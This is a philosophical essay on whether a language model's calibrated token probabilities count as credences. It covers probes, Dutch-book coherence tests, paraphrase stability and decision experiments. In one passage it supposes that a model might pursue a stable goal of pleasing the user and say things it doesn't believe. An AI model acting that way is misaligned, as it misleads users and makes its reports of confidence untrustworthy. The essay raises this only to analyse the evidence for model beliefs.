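We can use such a score to compare the candidates in the capitals quiz. On the questions where Recall and Fame conflict, the probabilities that Recall would give alone have a Brier score of 0.30, and Fame's score 0.68. The calibrated balance scores best, at 0.21. If accuracy were all that mattered, the balance would be the best candidate for a credence.

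However, accuracy alone doesn't show that a state represents truth, because the state can coincide with truth on the test sentences without representing it. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined probes by Azaria and Mitchell that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had apparently detected something that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences.

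The second criterion, coherence, is meant to catch failures of this kind. Credences should obey the laws of probability and stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same credence as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The state should also cover compound sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

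Herrmann and Levinstein consider coherence too weak a test on its own, since probabilities for "most Westerners believe this" can be nearly as coherent as probabilities for "this is true". Coherence also doesn't rule out a mixture of mechanisms. If two mechanisms each assign probabilities that obey the laws of probability, any average of them with fixed weights obeys those laws too. For instance, if each mechanism's probabilities for p and "not p" add up to 1, the averages also add up to 1. A perfectly coherent output could therefore come from two mechanisms that disagree about almost everything.

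Uniformity requires that researchers can read the state in the same way for every subject. Recall and Fame compete over capitals, but different mechanisms might compete over dates or chemical formulas. If the balance between each pair were set in a different part of the network, the model would track the truth separately for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein say that the model would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. This is close to the system-level reply, and they don't dismiss it. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because a scattered representation is of little use to an interpreter who doesn't know where to look. Better methods for finding such representations could make the requirement easier to meet.

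The last criterion, use, is the hardest for the balance to meet. The model must rely on the state to produce its output, which researchers can test by changing the state and checking whether the output changes. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a person who wants to stay dry can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers alter the state so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" counts as false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the model was using the state as a belief.

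If the network first combines the contributions of Recall and Fame in the final logits, the difference of 0.85 between them is itself the output, and nothing later in the forward pass can use it. To meet the criterion, the network would have to combine them earlier, in a state that also affects other things, such as whether it adds "I think" to the answer. The rating that Kumaran and colleagues found at the line break after an answer has such an effect, because it helps determine the model's later report, but it concerns an answer the model has already given.

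On the internal account, therefore, the balance between the two mechanisms is a credence if some state carries it and later processing relies on that state. It is an unresolved conflict if the mechanisms influence the output separately and nothing else in the network depends on how they compare. Calibration of the output can't show which is the case.

### Probes on single attention heads

A probe may not be able to settle it either. If it reads the running total after Recall and Fame have pushed in opposite directions, it detects only their net effect, which a single weak push would also produce. To distinguish the two cases, researchers have to measure each component's contribution before the contributions are added together.

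In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) trained probes on both the running total and single attention heads, and judged the results by Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. Large models' activity was strongly sensitive to truth, and steering it along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was only moderate, but training probes on diverse data produced directions that held across subjects. The results for single heads were particularly encouraging. They conclude that language models can have attitudes such as belief, at least on some accounts that define a belief by its role.

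This success at the level of heads both helps and hurts the system-level reply. It supports the view that networks contain belief-like states, but it also suggests that such states may belong to small parts. Suppose that one head represents "Canberra is the capital" as true, another represents it as false, and both meet the criteria. The internal account then implies two contradictory beliefs but doesn't determine what the whole model believes. Whether heads that meet the criteria ever conflict in this way is an empirical question, and the answer would matter more here than whether such heads exist.

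Mendozza and Søgaard used calibrated probes to measure coherence. If such a probe gives 0.7 for a head, that number comes partly from the researchers' calibration, as it would with a fitted temperature. The head may carry the information without having anything that amounts to a confidence of 0.7.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think that such methods leave out too much. Their main worry is that a state that meets all four criteria might be an acceptance rather than a belief. To accept a claim, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. An accepted claim influences what someone does, applies across subjects and has to fit fairly well with other things they accept. But beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to the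 next, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. A probe trained on true and false sentences can't detect this difference.

Friedman and Duede support their case with an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish use electric fields to find objects, and when they meet, they adjust these fields to avoid interfering with one another. Researchers had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They did not realise that prey produce much more localised signals until they watched fish catching prey. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede argue that researchers similarly need to know what a model does in many different settings before they can tell what role an internal state plays.

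This objection shows that the usual tests of use are too narrow, but it doesn't refute the internal account, because the use criterion already ties the state to behaviour. If changing a state makes a model answer "false" instead of "true", we learn that the state affects its answers to quiz questions, but not whether the same balance between Recall and Fame would guide the model when a wrong answer had serious consequences or when it could check a source. Friedman and Duede accept that work on mechanisms can produce important results, but deny that it can be the main part of the story.

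### The credence that makes sense of behaviour

Interpretationists go further and say that only behaviour matters. On this view, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves in complex ways that these states best explain. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss full belief, but the view extends naturally to degrees of belief. A system's credence in p would be the number that, together with its desires, makes the best sense of what it does.

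The 70/30 split is then a poor guide to credence. Like the person who is 70% sure of "Paris", a model whose goal is to be right and whose credence in Canberra is 0.7 should answer "Canberra" every time. Answering "Sydney" 30% of the time would serve that goal equally well only if its credences in the two cities were equal. So if we treated the sampled answers as free choices, we would conclude either that the model's credence in Canberra is 0.5 or that it doesn't choose its answers in order to be right. An interpretationist would do better to treat the random draw as part of the mechanism that produces the answers, and look at other behaviour to find the credence.

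Suppose the model can look the answer up. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Looking it up always gives the right answer but deducts 0.2 from the score. If the model has a credence of 0.7 in "Canberra", its expected score is 0.7 for answering at once and 0.8 for looking it up, so it should look it up every time. Now suppose instead that Recall controls everything the model does in 70% of runs, and Fame does in the other 30%. In each run the model acts as if it were nearly certain, so it never looks the answer up. Over 100 runs it answers "Canberra" about 70 times and "Sydney" about 30 times, matching the token probabilities.

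On this account, the two models differ in whether the balance between their mechanisms is a credence. It is a credence if it explains cautious behaviour within a single run, and an unresolved conflict if each run makes sense only as the work of one confident mechanism or the other. The cautious model can therefore have a credence even if it contains committed mechanisms. This is probably the most favourable account for the system-level reply, because it allows the whole to have a credence that no part has, but still requires more than a calibrated number. It also explains why a betting market doesn't have a credence. The odds guide the choices of people who use the market, but the market itself has no goals that would make sense of its behaviour.

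Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models behave coherently enough to have beliefs. They think models that write software provide striking evidence that they do. These models break a goal into smaller ones, write code, run tests and try again when something fails. It is natural to explain this by what the models believe about the code and what they are trying to achieve. But users set the goals, and many such systems start each session with no memory of the last. Pretraining, later training, a developer's instructions and a user's requests also all influence behaviour at once. Goldstein and Levinstein say the case for attributing beliefs is weaker if the result is "a patchwork of competing dispositional sources" rather than a coherent set of desires.

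They think instability may be the most serious threat. If a small change to a prompt makes a model act very differently, it is hard to explain its actions with one set of beliefs and desires. One could say that each session creates a different agent with its own beliefs. Alternatively, the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe in order to achieve it.

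Neither response fits easily with the argument from calibration. If each session is a separate agent, a success rate over thousands of sessions describes a population of agents and doesn't necessarily reveal any one agent's credence. If models try to please by saying things they don't believe, their answers are doubtful evidence of their credences, and Hofweber and colleagues' formula would fail for exactly the models that most plausibly have minds.

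Some evidence suggests that models' decisions have a graded structure. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, interpret their results as showing that models behave as if guided by probabilistic priorities among the attributes of their options. The models have only limited ability to say which attributes drive their decisions. Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief". An interpretationist can accept the "as if", because on this view having a belief amounts to behaving as if one had it in a rich enough range of situations. But a priority among attributes is not a credence in a fact. If a model gives more weight to price than to quality when it recommends a camera, this shows what guides its choice, but not how confident it is that the camera is cheap.

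### Minds whose parts disagree

The accounts so far are about a single credence that belongs to the model. Some philosophers think that even people often lack a single credence, because their beliefs come in separate fragments. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis described his own beliefs about Princeton. He had thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never believed all three together. Different fragments guided him in different situations, and when he noticed the inconsistency, he changed his mind.

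Andy Egan argues in *Seeing and Believing* (2008) that this kind of division can be useful. If perception produces some beliefs in us automatically, whether or not they are well founded, we are safer when those beliefs don't immediately affect everything else we think. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, in *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), describe a mind by listing what information is available to it for which purpose. Someone may fail to think of an English word that ends in "mt" yet recognise at once that "dreamt" is one, so the information is available to her for one task but not the other. In related work, Elga and Rayo extend this idea to degrees of belief by assigning a person a different set of credences for each kind of choice she faces.

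Lewis's fragments take turns guiding behaviour, whereas Recall and Fame contribute to the same forward pass. This is a reason to doubt that they are two such fragments, one with the belief that the capital is Canberra and the other with the belief that it is Sydney. To count as a fragment of belief, a mechanism should also be able to guide behaviour on its own in some situations, not just strongly influence the output. Perhaps Recall alone determines what the model writes about Australia in an encyclopedia article, and Fame alone determines what it writes in a holiday brochure. But if Fame only ever adds to the logit of well-known cities, it is better described as a bias.

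If both mechanisms qualify as fragments, a split output could represent the chance that each will direct what comes next. If the program draws "Canberra", the model will probably follow Recall and go on to describe the city's lake and parliament, whereas drawing "Sydney" would lead it to follow Fame. On this reading, 0.7 is the probability that Recall's fragment will direct the rest of the text. If Recall is right in 70% of the conflicts, 0.7 is also calibrated as a probability that its answer is right, even though neither fragment is 70% confident of anything.

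Elga and Rayo's approach also allows a different reading. The model might have one set of credences for answering quiz questions and another for writing articles, and 0.7 could belong to the first. It would then be a real credence, but only for quizzes, so we could not infer from it how confident the model would be when planning a journey. On this reading, whatever guides the model's behaviour in a quiz, including how much it hedges, must reflect the 0.7. If the quiz merely activates two confident fragments at once, the 0.7 measures their relative influence, and the conflict between them remains unresolved.

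Friedman and Duede mention fragmented belief as another reason to doubt that probes are enough, since each context might bring out a different belief. It is also a reason to be careful with calibration results, because researchers usually measure calibration in one format, such as questions with lettered options after a few solved examples. Even if a calibrated probability in that format were a credence, it might belong to only one fragment of the model's beliefs.

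### Decisive evidence that could point either way

All four accounts have to deal with the fact that a middling credence can be reasonable when nothing behind it is middling. Philosophers illustrate this with cases of inscrutable evidence. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, develops a version from Jason Konek. Amy wonders whether her package has arrived. She knows that it has if and only if the last digit of the prime number $2^{82{,}589{,}933}-1$ is 1 or 3. She also knows that the last digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, but she hasn't worked out which.

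Amy has all the information she needs, since the digit follows from arithmetic she understands. (It is 1. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat every four steps, and this power ends in 2.) So she knows her evidence proves either that the package has arrived or that it hasn't. She can't tell which, and a credence of 0.5 seems reasonable for her.

The case is meant to refute the view that a credence of 0.5 is a belief that the evidence makes something 50% probable. Amy has a credence of 0.5 but doesn't believe this, because she knows that her evidence makes the proposition either certain or impossible. The case also undermines one assumption behind the mixture argument, that middling confidence must come from middling signals. Both possibilities Amy considers are extreme, and her 0.5 comes from not knowing which is real.

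Lennertz instead explains Amy's case in terms of acceptance. We can accept Newton's laws to predict where a water balloon will land, even if we believe that Einstein's theory is true. Similarly, Amy can accept for practical purposes that the probability is 50%, which explains why she would take a bet at even odds or ask a neighbour to check her porch. Lennertz leaves open whether such an acceptance is itself a credence. It is if credences are whatever guides our bets and decisions. But if a credence has to be more like an estimate of the truth, Amy only acts as if she had a credence of 0.5.

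The dispute about the network also arises for a person. An interpretationist can say that Amy has a credence of 0.5 because attributing it to her makes sense of what she does. Someone who thinks a credence requires an internal estimate of truth may deny that she has one. If philosophers can't agree about Amy, we should not expect to settle whether a 70/30 split is a credence just by discovering which mechanisms produced it.

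Amy still differs in an important way from a network in which two signals merely add up. She knows that there are two possibilities, that one of them is certain given her evidence, and that a calculation would tell her which. So she might do the calculation before making an expensive decision, and she would become certain as soon as she had the result.

Lennertz describes a diner, Zelda, who works out a tip by her own complicated rules and keeps getting either \$45 or \$55. Her parking is about to run out, so she settles on \$50, although she believes this is not the right amount. Like Amy, she notices the conflict and chooses a middle value for a purpose. If her two calculations had blended into \$50 without her noticing, she would have named the same amount but had no reason to check her working.

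Suppose that a network has a component that becomes active only when Recall and Fame both push strongly towards different cities. The network then distinguishes a conflict of 5.00 against 4.15 from a single push of 0.85, even though both give Canberra a probability of 0.7. If this component makes the model hedge, ask for more information or look the answer up, then the network registers its conflict in a modest sense. Without such a component, the two pushes only partly cancel, like those of two people pushing a door from opposite sides, and this does not make the network undecided.

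Not every credence needs to come with such a signal, since people are often 70% sure of something without realising that conflicting memories are responsible. It is more reasonable to require that the balance respond to evidence about which side to trust, and that it affect more than the choice of the next word. A network that only adds its signals could meet this requirement if other mechanisms shifted the balance when the evidence warranted it and later steps depended on the result. A network with a fixed balance that affects only the next word would fail it, though both networks could give Canberra a probability of 0.7 and be right 70% of the time.

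## Tests of single distributions: coherence, stability and use in decisions

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If 0.7 is its credence, it should give 0.3 to the claim that Canberra is not the capital, and still give 0.7 to the original claim when it is reworded. The figure should change when the model is shown relevant evidence, such as a page from an atlas, but not when it is shown an irrelevant remark about coffee. The model should also accept bets that are favorable at a probability of 0.7 and refuse the others. Researchers can check all of this on a single question without knowing the answer, so they can use these tests where they cannot measure calibration.

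Researchers have applied these tests to token probabilities, to probabilities that a model states in its text, and to the model's choices. A result for one may not hold for the others, and much of the recent evidence concerns stated probabilities.

### Coherence and Dutch books

Exactly one of a claim and its negation is true, so coherent credences in the two add up to 1. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to "Canberra is the capital" and 0.4 to "Canberra is not the capital". If each probability is the price in euros at which the model will buy or sell a ticket that pays €1 if the claim is true, an opponent can sell it both tickets for €1.10. Exactly one ticket wins, so she pays out €1 and keeps 10 cents, whatever the capital is. If the probabilities had added up to 0.9, she could have bought both tickets and gained the same amount.

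A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit. Bruno de Finetti proved that an opponent can make one against a finite set of probabilities exactly when those probabilities break the laws of probability. In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) predicted that language models would be open to Dutch books. They argued that, under weak assumptions, a model gives a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to less than 1, or gives different probabilities to logically equivalent claims.

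Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested whether an opponent could guarantee a profit by betting against the probabilities stated by 15 models. They showed each model 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a given range. Four ranges and their combinations made 14 events. Each model answered each question in a separate session, giving a probability to four decimal places. Andrews and Sarkar then computed the largest profit the opponent could guarantee per unit of total stake, which is zero if the 14 probabilities are coherent.

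In one particularly incoherent case, the model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other happening. The first two add up to 0.7833. An opponent who bought a third of a ticket on each of them and sold a third of a ticket on the combined event would gain about 0.011 whatever the stock did.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, with all 15 Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ by a factor of about 100 in coherence, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

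Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one query, the incoherence fell to about what rounding would produce. David Lewis similarly corrected his beliefs about Princeton once he noticed that they conflicted. But a model that sees all the questions can make its figures add up as it writes them, so this coherence doesn't show that the separate answers came from a single set of credences. Andrews and Sarkar say that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its beliefs.

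### Coherence of token probabilities

In *Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?* (September 2026), Li, He and Li also tested token probabilities, which are closer to the 0.7 on the letter A. They compared two systems. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, is a typed-decision model, which answers a question with a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is an ordinary language model, which they ran as a chatbot with step-by-step reasoning switched off. They took Qwen's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to 1. This is nearly the normalised rule of Hofweber and colleagues, with one word for assent and one for dissent. In a separate run, they asked Qwen to state its probabilities.

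The 160 items came from two collections. In one, a model had to judge whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the other, it had to judge whether passages from a medical paper support the answer "yes", the answer "no", or neither. Exactly one of three labels was right for each item. For every label, Li, He and Li asked whether it was true that the label applied and, separately, whether it was true that it did not. This gave 480 pairs:

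| | Jev's probabilities | Qwen's token probabilities | Qwen's stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Qwen gave both a claim and its negation a probability below 0.5 in 196 of 480 cases. If these probabilities were its credences, it would consider both more likely false than true. For the entailment label, which says that one sentence follows from the other, it gave an average of 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and only 0.42 to "the label is ...".

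The same model's stated probabilities on the same questions erred in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues conclude that part of the incoherence comes from the method used to get a probability from the model. That seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who takes the token probabilities to be the model's credences, because the two sets of numbers can't both be its credences.

They also asked which of the three labels applied and recorded the probabilities of the option letters. For the same label, Qwen's letter probability differed from its "yes" probability by 0.13 on average, and Jev's differed by 0.09. A model that puts 0.7 on the letter A could easily give 0.57 or 0.83 to "yes" when someone asks whether A is right. Measuring calibration on the lettered options can't detect this discrepancy. Jev's probabilities for the three options always add up to 1, while its three "yes" probabilities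 add up to 1.14 on average.

These figures come from one chatbot and one specialised model, tested on two kinds of question. They don't directly measure pretrained models, for which the evidence of calibration is strongest. Other chatbots may also do better, since Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

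### What incoherence shows

People's probabilities are incoherent too. According to support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, people's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to about 1, but their probabilities for three or more exclusive possibilities add up to more than 1. Jev's figures follow this pattern, whereas Qwen's token probabilities for the three labels add up to only 0.71. Few would conclude from support theory that people have no degrees of confidence, so incoherence is weak evidence that a model has none.

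Incoherence is better evidence against identifying a credence with one particular number. If a model gives 0.11 to a claim and 0.42 to its negation, its credence in the claim might be 0.11, or it might be 0.58 (1 minus 0.42). With a person, one could look at how she bets, what she checks and how she hedges, and treat her figures as rough reports of a credence that also shows in her behaviour. Someone who has only a model's token probabilities and calibration record lacks that evidence. Both numbers come from the same kind of readout, and a good record on one form of the question doesn't show which form reveals the credence.

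Passing the test proves little, because coherence is as easy to fake as calibration. Li and colleagues point out that a system could give 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every negation, satisfying every rule they tested while conveying nothing about any item, much like Ada, who rated every answer 0.7. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained a model to avoid Dutch books. The profit available from betting on a claim and its negation fell by a factor of about 100, but in half the training runs the model ended up giving uninformative probabilities. Adding a reward for calibration prevented this. A larger, seven-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent, but it was also almost maximally confident on most items, which makes coherence easy to achieve.

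Coherence does not reliably separate a graded confidence of 0.7 from a conflict between two committed mechanisms, because a mixture with fixed weights can be perfectly coherent, and so can a network that adds logits. Suppose a model is asked whether Canberra is the capital. Recall adds 5.00 to the logit for "yes" and Fame subtracts 4.15, so "yes" gets 0.70. If both contributions change sign when the question is whether Canberra is *not* the capital, "yes" gets 0.30, and the two probabilities add up to 1.

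However, weakening a push changes the sum more when that push conflicts with another. If the word "not" weakens Recall's push by 10% and leaves Fame's unchanged, "yes" gets 0.41 and the sum rises to 1.11. If the network has only one push, of 0.85, and "not" weakens it by 10%, the sum is 1.02. So conflicts between strong mechanisms should tend to produce large violations at middling probabilities.

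Jev's violations do follow this pattern. They averaged 0.142 when it gave a label a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when the probability was within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Violations have less room to be large near 0 and 1, but a smaller difference remains in log-odds, which have no such limits. However, a weak and noisy signal would produce the same pattern, and TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture. Qwen's violations were about as large when it was confident as when it was not, so neither explanation fits them well.

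### Rewording the question

A credence is about what a sentence claims, so it should be the same whether someone asks "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" or "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?". *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used such paraphrases to compare the pretrained and chat versions of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Both versions date from 2023, so the comparison is better evidence about the effects of training after pretraining than about current models.

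Cox and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of two quiz collections and drew 12 answers to each question, spread over up to six wordings. The shares of different answers estimate the model's distribution over whole answers, though at a temperature of 0.6 rather than 1. They then calculated how much of the variation in meaning lay between wordings. With two wordings and six answers to each, about 17% would lie between them by chance if the wording made no difference.

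On TriviaQA, the share was 34% for the pretrained model and 38% for the chat model. On Natural Questions, it was 26% and 32%. The chat model was more sensitive on both collections, as one would expect if reward-based training damages more than calibration. Cox and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model generalises well from the wording of a question to its meaning. That conclusion seems too strong, because the model's share on TriviaQA is twice what chance would produce.

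They also measured how well the spread of a model's answers separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. They call this calibration, but it is closer to sharpness. On TriviaQA, dividing the 12 answers among six wordings instead of using one raised the chat model's score from 79.2 to 83.6 and hardly changed the pretrained model's (87.5 and 88.1).

Cox and colleagues treat the average over wordings as the model's true distribution for the question. Keeling and Street wanted an independent reason to think that such an average reveals a credence. The average's better separation of right from wrong answers gives some reason to think so. But averaging two guesses also improved people's estimates in Vul and Pashler's experiment, and that doesn't mean the average was already in their heads.

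More recent models' probabilities still vary with wording. Li and colleagues described the same event as "the label is not X" and as "the label is either Y or Z". Qwen's token probabilities for the two descriptions differed by 0.11 on average, and Jev's by 0.06. Li and colleagues didn't test ordinary paraphrases, so some of this incoherence may come from sensitivity to wording in general and have little to do with negation.

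Dragonevskiy argues that a pretrained model should sometimes fail this test because it predicts text well. Suppose half the authors in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it write 70% of the formal texts about it and 30% of the casual ones. A perfect predictor gives the claim 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after a casual one. An opponent can buy a ticket at 0.3, sell one at 0.7 and keep 0.4, whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model won't remove the gap, because these two probabilities minimize the pretraining loss.

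A predictor is right to use the style of a question when predicting text, because style is evidence about who is writing, though it is usually not evidence about the fact in question. If token probabilities shift with style in this way, they are probabilities of how a text continues, and for those questions they cannot be read as credences in propositions. It is unclear how often this happens. Most people who write an answer to a quiz question give the same one, which may be why the pretrained Llama 2 was the more stable version. Dragonevskiy tested token probabilities in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found them close to coherent within one question format. By combining bets across formats, or on a claim and its negation, an opponent could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. The worst results came from the largest model on facts it was unsure of.

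A jump in probability after a harmless rewording is some reason to suspect a conflict, because the balance between two strong, opposing influences is easily disturbed. But it can't establish a conflict, since a single mechanism that handles some wordings badly would also produce jumps. Stability can't rule out a conflict either, because if Recall and Fame both respond to the question's meaning and not its wording, no paraphrase will change their balance.

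### Relevant and irrelevant evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether confidence changes as evidence says it should. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o a question, sometimes with a text, and recorded the answer and the confidence the model stated in it. Confidence should rise with a text that supports the answer and stay the same with one that has nothing to do with the question. On SciQ, a set of science questions, they found:

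| Text added to the question | GPT-3.5: confidence | GPT-3.5: accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 67% | 0.93 | 73% |
| Supporting the right answer | 0.94 | 84% | 0.99 | 92% |
| Irrelevant | 0.71 | 53% | 0.86 | 70% |
| Contradicting the right answer | 0.83 | 57% | 0.88 | 68% |

Supporting text raised both models' confidence on all three question sets, and also raised it when Kim and colleagues measured confidence by token probabilities or repeated sampling. Stated confidence was generally higher with stronger evidence, such as a text from a reputable source instead of an anonymous post. These results are among the clearest signs that the confidence measures respond to reasons. Kadavath and colleagues had similarly found that an article about the rodeo hall of fame raised a model's predicted chance of success.

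Irrelevant text lowered stated confidence on these questions, though it should not change a credence. However, the experiment didn't hold the claim fixed. In Kim and colleagues' illustrative example, a model reads about flat tyres, answers "tire" to a question about animal cells, and states a confidence of 0.1. Low confidence is appropriate for that answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 14 percentage points with irrelevant text, so the model must have changed many answers, and part of the drop in confidence may be justified. A clean test would measure confidence in the same answer with and without the text.

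The results for false evidence are also hard to interpret as a failure. On primary-school mathematics problems, text that contradicted the right answer raised GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 0.74 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. A person who mistakenly trusted the same false text would also become more confident, and her credence would still be responding to evidence as credences do.

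Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to their stock questions without changing the claim. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became significantly less coherent when a note mentioned that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, or that her phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases in incoherence, up to a factor of ten, came from a note that expressed optimism and from one in which someone with little knowledge of forecasting guessed 70%. These two notes might count as very weak evidence, but the 14 probabilities should still be coherent. Relevant information, such as the company's name or a news headline, also made them less coherent.

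None of these experiments checked whether confidence changed by the right *amount*. If a model passed such a test, that would rule out a mixture with fixed weights, but not a conflict between mechanisms that each add to the logits.

### Decisions and an inferred belief

A credence should also guide action. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this in three domains with 500 cases each. In the medical domain, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the scientific domain, it read the materials of a survey experiment and judged which of two conditions would have the higher average outcome.

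For each case, they collected 16 outputs. Three were direct judgements of likelihood: a number from 0 to 1, a choice on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. For one decision, they gave the model no further instructions. For four, they told it to act if the probability was at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%. For another four, they offered it a bet that would win 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient had the disease and lose one point if not. For the last four, they told it that missing a case was 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as a false alarm.

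The three sets of four have matching probability thresholds. For example, a bet that wins four points or loses one is worth taking if the probability of winning is above 20%, and screening is worthwhile above the same threshold if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who maximises her expected score should therefore make the same decisions in all three versions.

Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number $z$, between 0 and 1, lies behind all the outputs for a case. For decision $j$, the log-odds that the language model acts are

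$$\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0,$$

so it acts more often the higher $z$ is. They set the scale by requiring that the probability the model states equals $z$ on average, and they interpret $z$ as its degree of belief. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three judgements of likelihood and predicted the 13 decisions from it, and then did the reverse.

They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Chance would give 0.5. For the most capable of the nine models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90% of the variance. The predictions scored much lower for less capable models. Those models' decisions still became more likely as $z$ rose, but the relation was weak and noisy. Allowing a second hidden number, or more flexible curves, didn't noticeably improve the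 predictions for any model.

For the strongest models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other outputs together. The predictions also held up when Smolin and Wilder tested them on a version of the decisions, or a whole domain, that they had left out of the fitting. Keeling and Street had said that a behaviourist about credence would need to show a model chooses consistently, and these results are the best evidence so far that some models do.

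The decision thresholds are evidence that $z$ is more than a rating of how ill a patient looks, although such a rating would also produce 16 correlated answers. For each decision, Smolin and Wilder estimated the value of $z$ at which a model acts half the time. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they show, these values were close to the thresholds in the instructions, whether the instructions mentioned a probability, a bet or a cost. If $z$ were only a rating of illness, we would not expect it to match a threshold of 5% in one case and 20% in another. A rating that does match such thresholds is hard to distinguish from a degree of belief.

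Weaker models departed further from the instructed thresholds. Like risk-averse people, they often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief too, but may not hold them as probabilities. The data fit that view, though attributing degrees of belief to a model explains less when its decisions are more weakly related to $z$.

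The thresholds also exclude one kind of conflict. Suppose a model has a $z$ of 0.15 for a patient. If two confident mechanisms take turns, with one that is sure of the disease directing 15% of the runs and one that is sure of its absence directing the rest, the instructions make no difference:

| Screen if the probability is at least | 5% | 10% | 20% | 33.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One credence of 0.15 guides every run | Always screens | Always screens | Never screens | Never screens |
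| Two confident mechanisms take turns | Screens in 15% of runs | Screens in 15% of runs | Screens in 15% of runs | Screens in 15% of runs |

If opposing mechanisms took turns guiding the model's actions, it would act half the time when $z$ is 0.5, whatever threshold the instructions gave. The results for GPT-5.6 Terra are clearly different. But the model would still pass the test if the mechanisms settled on a balance within each run and that balance then guided the report, the bet and the screening. Interpretationists would call that balance a credence, so the test rules out only the conflicts that they would not call credences.

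### Drift during reasoning

In Smolin and Wilder's published prompts, the model has to write out its reasoning before it gives a number or a decision. It may work out a probability in that text and compare it with the threshold. If so, the degree of belief that guides the decision exists only after some reasoning. Smolin and Wilder examined this in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For 30 cases in each domain, they had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning, then drew five stated probabilities after each.

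About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So a model's final confidence depends a good deal on the reasoning it happens to write, even when it starts from the same facts. Decisions and judgements of likelihood also predicted each other better when they followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different pieces. This is further evidence against the sceptic's appeal to a rating of illness, because the patient's profile was the same in both conditions.

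People also reach different conclusions when they think about the same facts on different days, and a belief that changes with reasoning can still be a belief. If each piece of reasoning had made the model nearly certain of one answer, nearly all the variation would have been between the pieces. Half of it was within them, so these runs don't look like a series of firm commitments to opposite answers. But neither model is among the strongest in the study, and stronger ones may drift less.

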